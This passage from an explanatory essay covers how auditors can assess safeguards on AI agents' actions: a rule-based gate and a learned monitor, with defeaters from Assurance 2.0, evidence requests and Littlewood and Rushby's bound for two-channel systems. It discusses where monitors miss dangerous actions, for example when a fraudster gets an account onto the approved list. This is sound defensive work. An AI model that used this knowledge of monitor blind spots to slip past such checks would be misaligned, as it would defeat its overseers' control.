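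A defeater is a recorded doubt about any part of the argument. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how to handle one. If an investigation confirms the doubt, the developers must change the argument, and perhaps the system, or explicitly accept a small remaining risk. If the investigation refutes the doubt, they keep the reasons on file for later assessors. Until someone resolves the doubt, the challenged claim and every claim that depends on it, including the top one, count as unsupported.

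A reviewer might object that the hazard list for the shop's rule omits refunds for parcels that nobody ordered. The $480 refund confirms this, so the shop has to change the rule. Another objection might be that all 200 test cases for the marketplace's monitor came from last year's frauds. The company would have to test the monitor on this year's frauds before relying on the 92%. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that developers deliberately look for such doubts, to guard against the tendency to notice only supporting evidence.

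*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the misuse of AI for cyber attacks. One claim in its example is that incident monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day. The example also gives a reason to doubt the evidence for this claim (a defeater). The paper assumes that the remaining doubt is minor and concerns only the speed of detection. It also notes that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to decide how much confidence is enough. An auditor could therefore accept a well-organised case with too low a threshold, and should ask who set the threshold and why.

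### The evidence an auditor should request

An auditor can ask for the same six things whether the marketplace chooses the rule, the monitor or both:

- **A hazard list.** It should name the ways that actions cause harm and the source of each entry, which should be something other than the written policy, such as a past loss.
- **Fresh cases from use.** Nobody should have used them to write the rule or train the monitor. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample needs about 200,000 actions to include 200 dangerous ones, so the company will also need cases from complaints and investigations, with a record of how it found them.
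- **Both error rates, with intervals.** The company should report them separately for each main kind of hazard, because an average can hide a kind that the system nearly always misses.
- **The overlap of misses, if it uses both systems.** Random checks of actions that both systems passed will rarely help. Even if 80 dangerous actions a month pass both, a sample of 10,000 will contain fewer than one on average.
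- **A change log.** It should cover the rule's text and the lists it reads, or the monitor's weights, threshold and surrounding software. A change to a drug list was enough to silence the hospital's smoking alert.
- **A repair record.** For each known miss, it should give the date, how the company found it, how long the repair took and what the repair did to both error rates on fresh cases.

The rule's text makes some of this evidence easier to collect, because a reviewer can see from it where to look for losses first. But a company that offers only the text and a replay of old verdicts hasn't supplied any of the error rates. A benchmark score for a monitor does supply error rates, but for the benchmark's cases rather than the company's own.

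### Forbidden actions with an exact definition

A hard rule, which allows no exceptions, is still the right choice when the company can define the forbidden action exactly and the gate can recognise it from trustworthy data. Suppose agents must never pay a bank account the finance team has not approved. The gate can compare each account number with the approved list. A monitor that caught 92% of these payments would let 8% through for no benefit.

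Such a rule may also be simple enough to have no relevant faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyse a complex safeguard with a simple backup, either of which can make the system safe. Their work began with Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, where one shutdown system has about 100,000 lines of code and the other is hard-wired and much simpler.

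We cannot multiply two safeguards' failure rates to get the chance that both fail unless we have evidence that their failures are independent. Littlewood and Rushby replace the simple backup's failure rate with the probability that it has any critical fault. If it has none, it never fails, so both safeguards can fail only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect. If we know these two probabilities, their product is an upper bound on the chance that both safeguards fail. For example, if the monitor misses 8% of unapproved payments and there is a 1% chance that the rule is imperfect, the bound is 0.08%.

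The calculation would not help with the marketplace's broad rule, which misses 300 dangerous actions a month and so certainly has faults. The calculation also requires the rule to capture what the company really needs, and an assessor may be uncertain about both probabilities for related reasons. Shared inputs need to be assessed separately. Littlewood and Rushby trace a 2008 Airbus A330 accident to a poor method of filtering sensor data, for which the aircraft had no independent backup. Similarly, if a fraudster gets an account onto the approved list, the payment rule will allow every payment to it.

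A narrow rule of this kind can work better alongside the monitor than the broad one. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 dangerous actions are payments to unapproved accounts, and that the monitor misses 8% of every kind of dangerous action. If the payment rule stops all 300, the company's misses fall from 80 to 56, which is 8% of the other 700. The rule adds no false alarms, because no payment to an unapproved account is allowed.
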